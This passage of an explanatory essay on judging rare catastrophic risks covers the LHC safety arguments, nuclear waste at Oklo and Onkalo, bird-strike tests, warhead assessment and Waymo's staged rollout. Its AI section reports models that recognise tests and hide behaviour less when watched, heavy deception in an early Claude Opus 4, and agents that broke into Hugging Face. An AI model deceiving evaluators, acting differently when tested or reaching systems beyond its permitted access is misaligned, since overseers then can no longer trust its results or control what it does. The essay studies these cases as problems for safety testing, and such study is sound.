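| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Once the calculated risk is far below the risk from a possible flaw, lowering it further therefore makes almost no difference to the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in Oxford in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. With the same two guesses about flaws, the total risk would still be 1 in a million.

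The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent.

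Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity produces heat. At Castle Bravo, the physicists understood the relevant theory but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, the only one of these three errors that rechecking the calculations would have caught.

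Ord and colleagues also counted the RHIC reviewers' neglect of survival bias as a proven flaw. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, that example is weaker than they thought. Kent found a clearer flaw in how the reviewers interpreted their own limits, although this was not a mistake about the physics.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability would have to be below about 0.15 per cent, given the world population in 2008. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the LHC needed further safety analysis before going ahead.

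A sceptic can reply that 0.15 per cent is very high for such an exotic disaster. Stable black holes require several unlikely things to be true at once, and a mistake in one paper about white dwarfs would not make those things true. This is a good reply, but it depends on reasons independent of the paper for thinking the danger unlikely. People can use the formula to see which number they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

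Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure of 1 in a billion should stand, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

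Some tiny probabilities are still trustworthy under the formula. Anyone can calculate the chance of winning a lottery, for example, because the mechanism is simple and the operators run it repeatedly. Tiny probabilities are least trustworthy when they are for something that has never happened and come from a long argument that nobody can test as a whole.

### How independent arguments help

A second argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent. The chance that both fail is then 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the possibility of flawed arguments adds 1 in a billion to the total risk, compared with 1 in a million for a single argument.

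The risk estimate depends heavily on whether the two safety arguments are independent. If one flaw in ten affects both, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000. That possibility then adds 1 in 10 million to the estimated risk, a hundred times as much as if the arguments were fully independent. Kent raised this problem for RHIC. Physicists had a theoretical case against dangerous strangelets and a separate limit on the risk based on observations of the Moon or the stars, but they needed theory to calculate that limit. If the theory was wrong, the limit might be wrong too.

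Ord and colleagues thought Giddings and Mangano had handled this better, because each part of their case still works if the previous part fails. The last part, about dense stars, depends mainly on how gravity and ordinary matter behave at distances much larger than a black hole, so it would still hold despite many mistakes about what happens inside one. But Giddings and Mangano wrote every part, and Mangano worked at CERN.

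Independent people are therefore as important as independent arguments. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two then criticise each other's work over several rounds. Kent made a similar proposal earlier, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. In ordinary research, scientists can reasonably ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but he thought this habit was dangerous when the idea describes a way the world could be destroyed.

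### The Oklo reactors and nuclear waste

Natural analogues can also help assess harm that is too slow to observe. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, so nobody can test a permanent store for its full lifetime. But in 1972, French scientists found that nuclear waste had formed naturally about two billion years ago and that much of it had stayed in place.

Scientists examining uranium ore from Oklo, in Gabon, found slightly less uranium-235 than expected. Most reactors use this form of uranium as fuel. Today it makes up about 0.72 per cent of natural uranium, too little to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water. But uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so two billion years ago it made up nearly 4 per cent, about as much as in modern reactor fuel. Groundwater seeped into the rich ore and slowed the neutrons, which allowed a chain reaction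 to start. The natural reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced plutonium and other radioactive elements like those in spent fuel.

At Oklo, most of the uranium and plutonium stayed within a few metres of where it formed, with no canister around it. The plutonium has since decayed, but geologists can work out where it was from the elements it left behind. Much of the iodine, caesium and strontium moved away, as did most of the gases. Oklo is therefore good evidence that rock can hold some kinds of nuclear waste for an extremely long time, though it may not hold others.

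Geologists could find Oklo only because it survived. Uranium dissolves readily in water that contains oxygen, so similar reactors elsewhere may have washed away without trace. The record may therefore be biased towards reactors that survived. A similar bias arises, for a different reason, when observers can study only histories they survived. Oklo shows that containment is possible under favourable conditions, but not how often it happens. That is still useful to engineers, who don't need a typical site and can look for one with little oxygen in the water and little water movement.

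Even a well-chosen site differs from Oklo, because people have to dig tunnels, bring in hot fuel and seal everything afterwards. In Finland, the company Posiva plans to bury spent fuel about 430 metres down in ancient bedrock, in a repository called Onkalo. It will seal the fuel in iron canisters with copper shells five centimetres thick and surround them with clay that swells when wet. Posiva aims to isolate the fuel for more than 100,000 years, according to Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*. To last that long, the copper must corrode by less than half a thousandth of a millimetre a year on average. Oklo had no copper shell, so evidence that the copper can last has to come from laboratory experiments, models and natural deposits of copper.

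Finland's nuclear safety authority, STUK, emphasises that safety depends on the canister, the clay and the rock together. These barriers are not fully independent. Meltwater from a future ice sheet, for example, might wash away some of the clay and let the copper canister corrode faster. In December 2025, STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* identified long-term safety as the main remaining uncertainty. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another type and still had to show how the change would affect the repository.

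STUK announced on 4 August 2026 that the project met the safety requirements for an operating licence. In *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), it reported that its staff and outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on supervision and assessment since 2000. The Finnish government granted the licence on 22 October, according to OKdiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). The licence is the first in the world for a repository of this kind and covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters.

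According to UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository*, Posiva still had to finish its tests and obtain separate approval from STUK before it could start burying fuel, and it had not announced a starting date. Posiva must reassess safety every ten years. Its licence runs until the end of 2070, but it expects to continue until the 2120s and then seal the site. By then, the oldest canisters will have been underground for about a century, or 0.1 per cent of the time they are supposed to last.

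The evidence for Onkalo is much less complete than for an airliner, but a mistake would probably do much less harm than one about an experiment that could end the world. A failed canister would leak slowly and affect a limited area. Until Posiva seals the site, people could bring the canisters back up, though it would be difficult and expensive.

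## Tests and simulations that stand in for the real event

Most new technologies have no natural analogue, so engineers imitate the real event and observe the result. They fire dead birds into engines, simulate exploding warheads and give AI models imaginary jobs. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a failure that people can't observe or don't want to cause. All proxies face the problem of relevance, which is the difficulty of knowing whether they resemble reality in every way that matters.

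### Firing birds into engines

Birds often fly into aircraft engines, mostly near airports, so American regulators require each new type of engine to pass bird-strike tests. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the tests as they stood that year. In one, engineers fired a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird for very large engines. The engine was allowed to stop working, but not to catch fire, throw blade fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. In the others, they fired eight birds of one and a half pounds or sixteen of three ounces in quick succession. An engine failed these tests if it lost more than a quarter of its power.

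Experts dispute many details of these tests. The rules specify a bird's weight but not its species, and testers often use chickens because they are cheap, even though airliners rarely hit chickens. Birds of the same weight can differ in density, which affects how much of the bird each blade hits at once. After a cormorant badly damaged an engine in 2004, the airline blamed the bird's unusually meaty build. Birds in real flocks don't arrive one at a time, and there can be far more than sixteen of them, as when one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas.

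The tests also did not include flocks of large birds, although geese fly in flocks. In January 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549. The pilots landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. A test of a single engine cannot reveal that a shared cause, such as a flock, can disable both engines at once.

A Rolls-Royce specialist told Purdue University that better computer simulations of bird strikes reduce the number of expensive engine tests. But the simulations need accurate data on how flesh and bone behave at very high speed, and these tissues are hard to model because their strength depends on the direction of the force.

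Despite these doubts, the tests do find bad designs. In 1970, Rolls-Royce fired a bird into its new RB211 engine, and the light carbon-fibre fan blades shattered. The company went back to titanium before the engine carried any passengers.

Engineers don't need perfect tests to establish ordinary reliability, but imperfect tests can't establish extremely low failure rates. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Suppose tests show that an engine fails once in 1,000 bird strikes, but one strike in a million differs from the tests in some way that destroys the engine. The true failure rate is then only 0.1 per cent higher than the tests suggest. If the claimed rate is one in a billion, the same oversight makes the true rate about a thousand times higher than claimed. Downer thinks airliners reach such low rates because manufacturers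 keep designs stable and learn from long service, not because the tests are that good.

### What makes a good proxy

A good proxy must fail when the real system would fail. Suppose a new design has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and safe designs always pass a certain test. If 95 per cent of dangerous designs would fail the test, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6 per cent. If only 10 per cent of dangerous designs would fail it, a pass lowers the chance to about 9 per cent, so the test is hardly worth running.

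Repeating a weaker test helps only if each run has a new chance of revealing the flaw. If the test misses the flaw because the laboratory is warmer than the real environment, a thousand passes provide no more evidence of safety than one. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet had a similar fault, because the cabin section it used was more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service.

Testers often guard against such mistakes by making the test harsher than reality. This is usually sensible, but if safe systems often fail the test, people learn to dismiss failures.

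### Confidence without knowledge

A safety activity can give people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". Rae and Alexander (2017) call this probative blindness in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*.

One case is the lithium-ion battery of the Boeing 787. In November 2006, the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. The conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure and the calculation of its risk. Boeing and the American regulator both reviewed the analysis, but neither found the mistake. In January 2013, within the airliner's first 52,000 flight hours, short circuits spread from cell to cell in the batteries of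 two aircraft. One battery caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing in Japan.

Even if the nail had perfectly imitated a real short circuit, one test would have been very little evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, one passed test rules out only a probability of failure above 95 per cent. GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Investigators later found that the scanners' settings could not show the defects the company was looking for, so the low rejection rate was no evidence of good manufacturing.

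In other cases, the test worked and people rejected the result. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, its crew tested the cement that was supposed to seal the well. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe. If the seal was sound, the pressure should have stayed low, but it rose. The crew decided that fluid around the pipe was squeezing it. They then measured the pressure in a different pipe, where it stayed low, and accepted that as a pass.

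Engineers made a similar mistake during the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Software for estimating damage from falling foam predicted dangerous damage. The engineers believed the software overestimated damage, so they judged the actual damage acceptable. Their doubts about this judgement became less prominent as the result passed up to the managers, who took it as confirmation that the shuttle was safe.

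Rae and Alexander studied four programmes that had ended in serious accidents or incidents, so their cases can't show how common probative blindness is in successful projects. Their method also identifies it only in hindsight. A sound test of a safe system leaves everyone confident too, so unchanged confidence is not always a bad sign. A test's value depends on whether a dangerous system would have produced a different result, and whether anyone would have believed it. People are more likely to believe such a result if testers write down beforehand what will count as a failure.

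### Nuclear warheads without nuclear tests

The largest attempt to maintain confidence in a technology without full tests is the upkeep of American nuclear weapons. The United States exploded more than 1,000 nuclear devices in tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then, its warheads have aged and engineers have replaced some of their parts. Every year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories must state whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure.

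Since 2001, the laboratories have supported these judgements with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Eardley (2005) and other members of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, described the method in terms of "gates", which are conditions a weapon must meet to work. For example, a hydrogen bomb has two stages, and the first explosion must be strong enough to set off the second. The margin, *M*, is the difference between the expected performance and the minimum needed. Analysts divide it by the uncertainty in that difference, *U*, to get the ratio

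*M*/*U*.

Suppose the second stage needs at least 5 units of energy from the first, and calculations predict 8. The margin is 3 units. If the uncertainty is 1.5 units, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If the ratio were below 1, the uncertainty would be larger than the margin, and the weapon might not work. Engineers can raise the ratio by replacing aged parts or running experiments that reduce the uncertainty.

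Converting the ratio into a probability requires further assumptions. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means that the weapon has about a 1 in 44 chance of missing the minimum when *U* is one standard deviation, and about a 1 in 30,000 chance when *U* is two. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ideas underlying quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU)* also stresses the need to separate random variation from lack of knowledge. Testing more copies of a part can show how much the copies vary, but it can't reveal an effect that the analysts left out of their model.

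Records of past nuclear tests are essential because scientists can compare simulations with them. Laboratories can still test components and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but only the old records cover the whole event. The National Research Council's *Review of the DOE National Security Labs' Use of Archival Nuclear Test Data* (2009) examines how the laboratories use these records.

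Congress asked the National Research Council to evaluate the method because of concerns about how the laboratories were using it. In 2009, the National Academies called it "a sound and valuable framework" for assessing confidence in the weapons, but warned against treating it as the only justification for the yearly assessments, which also draw on component tests and investigations of defects. The review endorsed the reasoning but could not check the answers because, as Eardley and colleagues pointed out, the halt in testing rules out direct verification by experiment.

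Even a full nuclear test was a proxy for use in war. Downer cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that engineers involved in testing American ballistic missiles privately doubted how far the results applied to real operations.

In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume. A few days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

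The American programme extends confidence in tested designs but does not validate untested ones. In the 2000s, the laboratories proposed a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they hoped to approve without a nuclear test. Supporters argued that its larger margins would make up for the lack of testing. This could be right if the uncertainty were well understood, but a new design can fail in ways that never arose in the old tests, and analysts have no record from which to estimate that uncertainty. Congress stopped funding the project.

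A warhead must also never explode by accident. Jones (2023) writes in *Chasing the Black Swan* that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment doesn't rely only on calculated risks. It tries to keep designs simple, so that analysts can list everything that might affect safety, and it uses several independent protections. It also gives some scientists freedom to look for unexpected problems even after the official assessment is complete. Jones admits that this can look like an unproductive expense. Nobody can say in advance what the scientists will find, but a fixed list of tests would probably miss dangers that nobody had thought of.

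### When a model matches past data

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz explained in *Science* in 1994 why agreement with past data does not verify a model. They were writing about the earth sciences, where governments used groundwater models to judge whether nuclear waste would stay in place for thousands of years. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a fallacy, since a false model can make the same predictions.

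A model can give the right result because its errors cancel. Suppose a model of a warm object overestimates both the object's heat gain and its heat loss by 10 units. The model will get the temperature right. If the heat gained then doubles and the heat lost doesn't, the first error may grow to 20 units while the second stays at 10, and the model will be wrong. Modellers often make the problem worse by adjusting uncertain numbers until the model fits the data, so a good fit is partly a result of the adjustment.

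Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that nobody can verify a model of an open natural system, meaning one with influences that the modellers don't fully know. Observations can only partially support such a model. They thought models were most useful for exploring what might happen and for finding where more data are needed.

This standard may seem too strict, since no scientific theory could be verified in such a strong sense. Weather forecasters can't verify their models either, but they know roughly how far to trust them because they compare predictions with results every day. A model that predicts data its makers had not seen also deserves more confidence than one fitted afterwards. These checks help most when the new conditions are similar to the old ones. A model of nuclear waste can match twenty years of measurements and still leave out something that matters only after a thousand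 years.

### AI models that recognise tests

Software, unlike an engine, may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving.

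AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that they had tried to train models not to hide their actions from people. In their tests, the rate of covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

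One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts with real conversations between people and an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains that the method keeps the beginning of each conversation and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and nearly all of those in some traditional tests.

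Before releasing the models, OpenAI estimated how often they would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. It could check these estimates after the release. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. Few other proxies for rare harm have been checked so directly.

The method doesn't work for very rare behaviour. OpenAI says it can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. If people sent the model a billion messages a day, the same failure would happen about a hundred times a day. The method also relies on old conversations, which may be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model.

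Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in an ability test, its score gives only a lower limit on what it can do. METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In May 2026, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

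Lack of ability has been the main argument that AI models are safe. In 2025, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gave it as the chief reason to believe that AI systems at the time did not pose catastrophic risks. A model that can't do something dangerous is safe in that respect, whatever its preferences. If a model is capable of extreme harm but avoids it in laboratory tests, developers need a much stronger reason to think that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic listed finding such a reason as an open problem.

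Tests can change what a company releases. In early 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic, whose own tests had raised related concerns, trained the model further before releasing a later version in May. The tests gave strong evidence that the early version had a problem, but the later improvement was weaker evidence of safety, because training against a known fault may remove it only in situations that resemble the tests.

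### Forecasting rare AI behaviour

Testers can learn more from each question by measuring how close the model came to a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model would give a harmful answer even if it usually refused. They then used the riskiest questions in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest question in a much larger set would be.

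If *p* is the elicitation probability, they calculate a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. They assume that, among the riskiest questions, the score increases by the same amount each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten. They draw a straight line through the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest question in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 2 per cent. A developer who had never seen a harmful answer could therefore predict that one would soon appear.

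The forecast is sensitive to errors in the small test. If the test put the chance for the riskiest of 1,000 questions at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance was 1 in 2,000, the forecast for 100,000 questions should have been about 0.6 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across test sets of different sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72 per cent of the time. But some of the first method's errors were very large, and its forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average.

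Most of these trials measured the chance of one exact harmful answer. This is quick to calculate, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller trial that looked for telltale words in any answer also gave fairly accurate forecasts. Jones and colleagues then used multiple-choice questions to forecast whether models would seek power or avoid being switched off. They acknowledged that a model's answers to these questions might not match its behaviour in more open situations.

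*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures rare behaviour more directly. It creates an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. If a particular harmful answer is a thousand times more likely from the unsafe version, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. This method can estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of including no harmful ones.

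Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare event in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, look for more extreme answers among similar prompts, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, the chance of passing four stages is 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models gave extremely long answers. But they generated the prompts artificially, and warn that the results are not estimates of how often such answers would occur in real use.

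The forecasts by Jones and colleagues similarly assume that the test questions and the real questions come from the same source, and that the straight line continues. The largest set they forecast was at most a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 questions to a billion, because that only makes the line twice as long on a logarithmic scale, but they haven't checked.

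The assumption about the source of the questions seems the weaker one. People who want dangerous instructions change their questions when a model refuses, and people find new uses for models as the models gain abilities. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after finding a way to communicate that their developers had not intended. Testing a larger sample of ordinary questions would not have helped anyone estimate the chance of such a break-in.

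## Staged deployment

Tests can only imitate real use, so eventually someone has to use the technology in practice. Staged deployment expands that use gradually, with each step depending on the results of the one before. For example, a company might run five driverless cars in one suburb and add more only if those five cause no serious crashes. Few people object to the general approach, but it is less clear how much larger the second stage can safely be, or whether the approach works at all when the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

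### The worst case after a safe start

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence a safe first stage gives in the safety of a second. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about anything the assessors can't justify.

They require only one belief, the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, such as a fatal crash. The remainder, 1 − *P*, is the prior doubt. They don't require an estimate of how dangerous the system would be with such a fault, because engineers can rarely justify one.

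Suppose the system has run for some time without a mishap, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through that time. If the next period is five times as long as the past one, a faulty system would get through both with probability *x*⁶. When *P* is 0.9, the chance of no mishap in the next period, given the safe record so far, is

(0.9 + 0.1*x*⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1*x*).

The numerator is the chance of getting through both periods, and the denominator is the chance of getting through the first. Nobody knows *x*, so Bishop and colleagues use the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result smallest.

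If *x* is 0, a faulty system would certainly have failed by now, so its clean record rules out a fault. If *x* is 1, the fault is so rare that it will almost never matter. The worst value lies between these extremes, at about 0.69, and gives a result of 0.94. Such a fault had a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden so far, but has only a 16 per cent chance of staying hidden through the next period, which is five times as long. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that there was no fault can therefore be at least 94 per cent sure of avoiding a mishap during that period.

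The method's weak point is *P*. Bishop and colleagues think *P* could plausibly be high for a driverless truck in a mine, where a simple emergency brake might deal with every hazard, but not for a car on public roads. For the car, *P* can instead be the probability that the danger is too small to matter over the period in question, but this limits the method to short periods early on.

A single mishap also destroys all the confidence, since it proves that the system has a fault. This will rarely count against an acceptably safe car in early use, because a car meant to have at most one serious accident in 100 million kilometres should have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one in the first 100,000. But once enough of these cars are on the road, some will have accidents even if the design is acceptably safe, and assessors then have to switch to ordinary accident statistics.

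### How fast to expand

The calculation covers a given amount of driving, which a growing fleet completes sooner. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, its total driving grows with the square of time. Driving another five times the distance already covered multiplies the total by six, so the time since the start grows only by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. After a year without a mishap, the company therefore has the required confidence for the next 1.45 years instead of the next five.

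In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years. If it kept the fleet at five, the record from those two years would cover the next ten years. If it added ten vehicles a month, the record would cover only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the covered period above 15 months.

Faster growth shortens the future period that a safe record covers. If a fleet's total driving doubles every year, it reaches six times the present total in about 2.6 years, however long the company has been operating. The period covered therefore stays the same length even as the safe record grows.

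### Risks that allow no second failure

These results are useful when people can accept a few per cent chance of a mishap. For irreversible harm, the tolerable risk may be far smaller. Suppose the next period is equal to the past one. The worst-case chance of a mishap is then the largest possible value of

(1 − *P*)(*x* − *x*²)/(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

When the prior doubt is small, the denominator is almost exactly 1. The largest value of *x* − *x*² is a quarter, when *x* is one half, so the remaining risk is about a quarter of the prior doubt. A remaining risk of one in a million would require a prior doubt of no more than about four in a million. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

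| Next period compared with the past one | Worst-case risk if the prior doubt is 10 per cent | Prior doubt needed for a risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---:|---:|
| A tenth as long | 0.4 per cent | 29 in a million |
| Equal | 2.6 per cent | 4 in a million |
| Five times as long | 6.0 per cent | 1.7 in a million |
| 100 times as long | 9.5 per cent | 1.1 in a million |

An argument strong enough to justify a doubt of four in a million would almost meet the target without any trial. The safe first stage improves the figure only fourfold, so nearly all the assurance has to come from somewhere else.

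Very small steps lower the risk of each step but not of the whole programme, so they do not solve the problem, although the first row might suggest that they do. If the only sign of a fault is the catastrophe itself, a programme that reaches a billion trials in a hundred steps has run the same risk as one that reached that number directly. Staging helps only if people can stop after limited harm, as a car company can stop after the first death instead of the thousandth, or if lesser failures give a warning.

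In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply reasoning like that of Ord and colleagues to systems that regulators have already approved. Suppose people are 99 per cent sure of a claimed failure rate of 1 in a billion per use, and believe that if the claim is wrong, the rate is still no worse than 1 in 1,000. The first use then carries a risk of up to about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed rate.

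Safe use reduces this risk slowly. If people start 80 per cent sure that the accident rate is below 1 in 100,000 uses, they need about 1,000 uses without an accident to bring the worst-case risk on the next use down to 1 in 10,000.

### What makes a stage informative

A small trial can justify a larger one only if the early stages resemble the later ones, harm shows up before people expand the deployment, and people can reverse each step.

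The next stage's resemblance to earlier ones matters because the formula assumes that a fault is equally likely to appear in every period. If the next stage introduces new dangers, a faulty system might have been certain to pass the earlier stages and certain to fail this one. In that worst case, the safe record is no evidence that the system is sound, and the risk of failure equals the initial probability that the system is faulty. If that probability was 10 per cent, the risk is still 10 per cent, however long the record.

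Delayed harm can also defeat staging, as it did with asbestos. If a harm takes five years to appear and a company doubles its sales every year, sales will be 32 times as large by the time anyone sees it. Near misses can provide an earlier signal. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that developers should monitor near misses and correct their causes without waiting for deaths. Monitoring them works only if they are much more common than the accidents they warn of.

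Reversing a step may mean grounding a fleet or withdrawing a drug. This can become harder over time, which is part of the Collingridge dilemma. The reversal also has to undo the harm, or at least stop it from growing.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of driverless cars can't be confident that a car is safe until they have deployed it widely, but they need that confidence to justify deploying it. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that collects 100 million miles of road data and uses them to build simulations. A danger that arises on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the data. If there are 100 such dangers, about 37 will be missing, and cars on the road will meet one of them about every 2.7 million miles.

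They propose deploying the car when the best available evidence suggests it is safe enough, then using what happens on the road to reduce the remaining doubt. They warn that this must not become an excuse for releasing a poor design and fixing it later.

Waymo has expanded roughly in this way. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS, the American insurers' institute whose study of injury crashes came up earlier, also found 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds that a driver would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, so good results in one city did not guarantee equally good results in the next.

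According to Waymo's latest figures, its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths up to June 2026, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The percentage is uncertain because there were so few crashes, but the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent if the estimate for human drivers is right.

Such comparisons warrant caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study included no driverless miles on freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have also fallen by 82 per cent, and airbags inflate whether or not anybody is in the car. Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures seem less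 important, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

One such failure appeared after Waymo extended its public rides to freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way.

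Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles to install new software. Nobody had died or been injured, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, at first only in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

Waymo's trouble with construction zones is a good example of staging that worked. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, Waymo had told reporters that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That experience had not prepared the cars for closed freeways. The fault appeared while freeway service was still limited, and Waymo could stop the service within a day because it owned every car. But its first fix failed, so expanding right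 after the April changes would have spread the fault further.

More stages of this kind remain. For instance, none of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow. Monitoring may become harder as more companies expand, because Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS says the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Gene drives

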